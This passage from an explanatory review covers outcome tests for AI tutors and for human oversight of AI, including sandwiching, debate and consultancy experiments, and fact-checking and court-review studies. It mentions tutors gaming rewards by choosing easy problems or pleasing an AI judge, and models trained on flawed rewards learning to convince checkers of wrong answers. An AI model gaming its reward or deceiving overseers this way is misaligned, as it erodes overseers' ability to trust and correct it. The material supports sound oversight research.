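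Macina and colleagues also relied on ratings to evaluate the finished tutors. Most competent tutors produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29, too close to rank them well, so the team based its claims about quality mainly on other models' assessments of the teaching. Their largest tutor did very well on these assessments, and its replies beat human teachers' replies 89% of the time on one set of conversations. They have not tested it with real students.

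Other projects also combine outcomes and ratings. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewards a tutor's message if a model predicts that the student's next reply will be correct. A tutor could raise that score by asking trivial questions, but GPT-4o also grades the teaching quality of each message. *PEARL* (2026) scores whole conversations on a longer list of criteria, including not giving away answers, managing the student's mental load and giving emotional support. Such criteria block the tricks that somebody has thought of, but the tutor may then learn to get high scores from the judge without teaching well.

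### Teaching to the test and choosing easy tasks

A tutor can also neglect whatever its test leaves out. In the experiment by Macina and colleagues, training more than doubled how often the largest tutor asked students to justify their reasoning, from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves. But it stopped assigning independent work. Working alone benefits students over many problems, and each training conversation covered just one. The tutor also offered hardly any encouragement, which a simulated student doesn't need.

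A longer test would reward more of what matters, but it would make training slower and more expensive, and make it harder to tell which of the tutor's actions had helped.

A tutor that chooses the problems can raise its score by making them easier. Suppose a student gets 95% of easy problems right and 60% of hard ones. A tutor rewarded for right answers gains 35 percentage points by switching from hard problems to easy ones, even if the student learns nothing. Macina and colleagues prevented this by choosing the problems themselves, but a tutor that adapts to each student needs to be able to choose the problems.

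In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm choose the difficulty of each student's next problem in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The algorithm aimed to raise the student's estimated mastery of the topic, not the share of right answers. It estimated mastery from the number of serious attempts a student needed and the quality of the student's conversations with a chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and started the one with the most predicted progress.

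Estimated mastery can also mislead, since the algorithm will favor any sequence whose benefits it overestimates. The researchers therefore judged the algorithm by a written exam that did not depend on its estimates. Students took the exam in person without AI, and external graders marked it. The researchers randomly assigned students to either the algorithm or a fixed sequence from easy to hard, and everyone had the same chatbot.

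Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The researchers excluded 277 others for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating, but they found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. This is good evidence that an algorithm can optimize an estimate of learning without sacrificing actual learning. The algorithm chose only the problems, however, so the result doesn't establish the same for a tutor that is being trained in what to say.

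An exam like this is a useful check on any of these methods, as long as developers keep it out of training. If they repeatedly adjusted the algorithm to raise scores on the same exam, they would start teaching to that test too, and would need a new exam to find out whether students were still learning more.

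## Using outcome tests to judge human oversight of AI

A person who checks an AI's work can get help from a second model, which might search for evidence, point out flaws or argue that the work is wrong. The checker is then the recipient of the help, and the outcome is whether her verdict is correct. If she judges 80 out of 100 AI-written claims correctly, her *judge accuracy* is 80%.

Developers use human checkers' verdicts to train models and to decide which ones to release, so the checkers' common mistakes can end up in the model. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on a flawed reward can become better at convincing people of wrong answers. Checkers' approval is therefore weak evidence that the work is good unless somebody has measured how often those checkers are right.

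### Testing checkers who know less than the AI

The hardest case is an AI that knows more than the person checking it. Methods for supervising such systems are called *scalable oversight*. To test a method, the experimenter has to know the right answers while the checker does not. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to arrange this called *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task that an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result.

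Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of experts. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. The other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story. Both groups could chat with a language model.

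| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, partly because they found ways to check its answers. They asked it for a quotation from the story, then looked it up. On exam questions, they asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

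The participants were also confidently wrong quite often. When the team combined their answers into a weighted vote, the result had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked, but people overseeing a real system often can't learn this way.

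Each group also had only four people, after the team dropped a fifth person from each who did far better alone than the others. This kept the participants less able than the model, as sandwiching requires, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

### Debate experiments from 2022 to 2024

In a plain chat, the checker has to find the AI's mistakes herself. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for different answers and the checker acts as judge. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Experimenters often compare it with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

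The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories. Judges who read the arguments did no better than judges who didn't. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

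Two later teams used questions from the same collection and got better results. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mostly from New York University's debate team and also tried GPT-4 as the debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument.

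| Experiment | Could judges read the story? | Judge accuracy without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Yes, for a limited time | 75% (quotations only) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | No | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | No | 78% (consultancy), 60% (no help) | 88% |

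The most likely reason for the conflict is the difference shown in the second column. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments, while a judge who can't see it depends on the quotations that debaters choose to reveal. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with AI judges. They did better with debate than without help when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where judges and debaters had the same information.

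Michael and colleagues also point to other differences. Their judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked. But Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy whether or not judges could speak, so the questions can't be the whole explanation.

Consultancy is also a harsher test than ordinary use of a model, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, but few people would use a model that was wrong that often. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges in 40% of cases. Judges were right 74% of the time on average, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was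 honest. If those rates held with a consultant who was honest 95% of the time, judges would be right in about 87% of cases, slightly more than with debate. They would still miss 40% of the lies, which matters more for oversight than their average accuracy does.

### Debate with human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate without hiding a text from the judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Across the human experiments, 507 participants each judged one debate.

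| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which method worked.

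The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the low starting score was partly bad luck, these people would have improved on a second try without reading anything. The percentages imply that the group had about 90 people, so 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The evidence is stronger if we include the people who read a debate before a group discussion. Across both sets of people, 61% were right immediately after reading, which is unlikely to be luck.

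The paper's title is too broad a claim about AI judges. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and significantly reduced that of the small model Gemma. It made no significant difference for the other two models in the table, or for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, which would also explain the earlier experiments. The larger AI judges' training data probably included most of the facts, so debate gave them less new information.

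They also ended up far more accurate than the people. The experiment supports debate as a way to improve people's verdicts, but gives no reason to prefer people to AI models as judges of such questions. To study judges with more to learn, the team also instructed models to hold a false or a true belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and left Claude Sonnet 4's at about 51%. The team had told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to abandon it for strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its view may just have been following the instruction to answer from it.

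Someone organising human checkers could combine several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence. The accuracy of these combined verdicts rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, and letting people discuss the debate did not raise it further. An overseer could also act on the verdicts people were very confident about and send the rest for further checking. After the debate, about 28% of verdicts were that confident and 75% of those were right, so one in four of the verdicts acted on would still be wrong.

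### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In October 2025, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments on fact-checking AI output, a task that developers already give to people. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, they took 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's chatbot to real users and asked people whether each was accurate. The ground truth was the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers.

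The team also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual people on 75.1%. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised the human score to 80.6%, still below the AI's. The AI's confidence was a good indicator of its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

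So the team used people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest, and the combination was right 89.3% of the time. The overall improvement was only 1.6 points because the 11-point gain applied to just the 280 sentences, which make up 15% of the total. The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

Next, the researchers tried to help people with the difficult sentences. They compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using separate groups that averaged 72 people. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the ten groups. The paper's text doesn't state the 45%, but it follows from the other figures.

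| Shown to the checker | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but it also led many to accept its mistakes. Over-reliance appeared whenever people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning, its confidence score or both. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect that fell just short of statistical significance, so it isn't clearly safe. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

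Quotations and search results helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be accurate and useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that help works when it lets people check an answer. Here, people did not need to see the AI's answer.

The team also tried a simple form of debate, showing people two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. This caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right, and overall accuracy was 65%. The debate contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, so people may have ignored much of it.

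The best kind of help depends on which cases people see. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. If people responded to the full set as they did to the difficult sentences, the version with reasoning and verdicts would raise their accuracy by about 11 points, and the quotations would raise it by about 7. A developer who tested on every sentence could therefore choose the wrong help for the sentences people would actually check.

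The team repeated the condition in which people had quotations, this time with more participants, to get majority verdicts. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3% and achieved complementary performance.

However, anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join this one. The 91.3% therefore came partly from people with practice, while the 89.3% came from the first experiment. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised the later figure. In a final round, they compared people with and without help at the same time, after many had practised:

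| | Earlier rounds | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without help, all sentences | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Individuals without help, difficult sentences | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Whole system, people without help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Whole system, people with quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |

Practised people working alone did about as well on the difficult sentences as the earlier group had done with quotations. They had probably learned to find and weigh evidence themselves, so the AI's searches no longer turned up much they would have missed. The AI's conclusions could still mislead them. When they saw its full output, including its confidence score, their accuracy on the difficult sentences fell from 74% to 70%.

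There is good evidence that people and AI do better when each judges the cases they are better at, because this worked both before and after practice. The evidence that the quotations help is weaker. They raised individual accuracy by 6 points in the round with separate groups, but this was the only significant improvement among nine kinds of help, and the analysis did not correct for trying so many. A developer who trains checkers would need to repeat the test as the checkers improve.

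### Reviewing default judgments

Courts also check large amounts of routine work. If a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can issue a *default judgment* for the creditor after checking that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment. In 4% of them, the audit found defects that should have prevented the judgment.

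The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1 that gives a verdict on each requirement, such as whether the creditor sued in time, and links the verdict to quotations in the case documents. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students would have the assistant. Three law students working as research assistants had already reviewed every case, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

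Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of the requirements, compared with about 88% for students without it, and took 26% less time per requirement. The assistant alone scored about 93%, so students using it did at least as well as students or the assistant working alone, though their lead over the assistant could be due to chance.

Those percentages need care, because only 89 of the 1,428 decisions in each group concerned a requirement that the case failed to meet. Someone who approved everything without reading it would also be right 94% of the time. One can work out the two kinds of mistake from the published rates:

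| | Accuracy | Defects found (of 89) | Valid items rejected (of 1,339) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Students alone | 88% | about 67 | about 144 |
| Students with the assistant | 94% | about 75 | about 76 |

The assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting valid items. Students also found about eight more defects with it, which is encouraging but could be chance. The court tends to miss defects instead. In a sample of 92 cases selected only because a creditor had requested a judgment, the court had granted every request, although six cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The students' results therefore don't show how much the assistant would help court staff catch more defects. Worledge and colleagues expect that it might help more when people have less time, but they have not tested this.

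Students accepted some of the assistant's wrong verdicts on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of its mistakes. Showing verdicts was probably safer here than in the fact-checking experiments because the assistant was right far more often than DeepMind's AI was on its difficult sentences, and because students could often settle a question by looking up the cited page.

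### When nobody knows the answer

All of these tests need known correct answers, but oversight matters most where nobody has them. Khan and colleagues expect AI systems to surpass expert knowledge, which would leave no ground truth to test against. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect, and suggest that they may already be missing for some moral questions.

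The objection is stronger against good results than against bad ones. If people miss an AI's errors on questions that experts can answer, they are unlikely to catch them on harder questions of the same kind. But people who catch those errors may still miss others when the AI knows more than the experts do. Researchers have three main ways to narrow the gap between the tests and that situation.

Researchers can create a gap in knowledge artificially by hiding the answers from the checker, as in sandwiching and the debates about hidden stories. They can also look at trends instead of single scores. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. If a method keeps working as the AI's advantage grows, it is more likely to work a little beyond the range tested.

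However, hiding a story from a capable reader imitates only one kind of advantage an AI could have over its checker. A future AI might reason in ways that its checker couldn't follow even with every document in front of her. It might also deceive people more skilfully than today's models do when researchers assign them the wrong answer to defend. Michael and colleagues note that their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that a stronger debater would find.

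The answer key can also be wrong. The debaters in that experiment, who had read the stories, thought the official answer was wrong in 3% of cases and completely ambiguous in another 10%. Suppose experts write the key for a set of two-choice questions and get 3% wrong. A perfect checker would score 97% and one who shared all the experts' mistakes would score 100%, so the test can't identify a checker who is better than the experts.

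Researchers could also use questions that nobody can answer yet but that later events will settle. A checker could judge an AI's forecast or its prediction about an experiment, and the researchers could score her verdict once the result was known. No expert needs to know the answer in advance, so the test can be used even when the AI is better than every expert at answering such questions.

Outcome tests take time, and their results depend partly on luck. If a checker approves plans that each have a 70% chance of working, about three in ten will fail even if she judged every one correctly. Researchers therefore need many cases to tell good checkers from lucky ones. They also can't wait for the outcome when a mistake would do irreversible harm, and some outcomes are never known. If a company follows an AI's strategy, for example, it won't learn how the strategy it rejected would have turned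 out.

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a computer can supply the ground truth. A proof checker, a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, can confirm a result that no person has been able to prove. Researchers could give people an AI's ordinary written argument for a statement, let them question the AI or watch a debate, and score their verdicts against a formal proof or disproof. The experiment would then include questions the experts could not answer on their own.

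But most of what people ask of AI, such as legal advice or a plan for a hospital, has no formal statement to prove. Even for software, a proof covers only the formal statement, which may leave out something users care about. A person has to judge whether the statement captures what users want, and testing that judgment still requires someone who knows the right answer.
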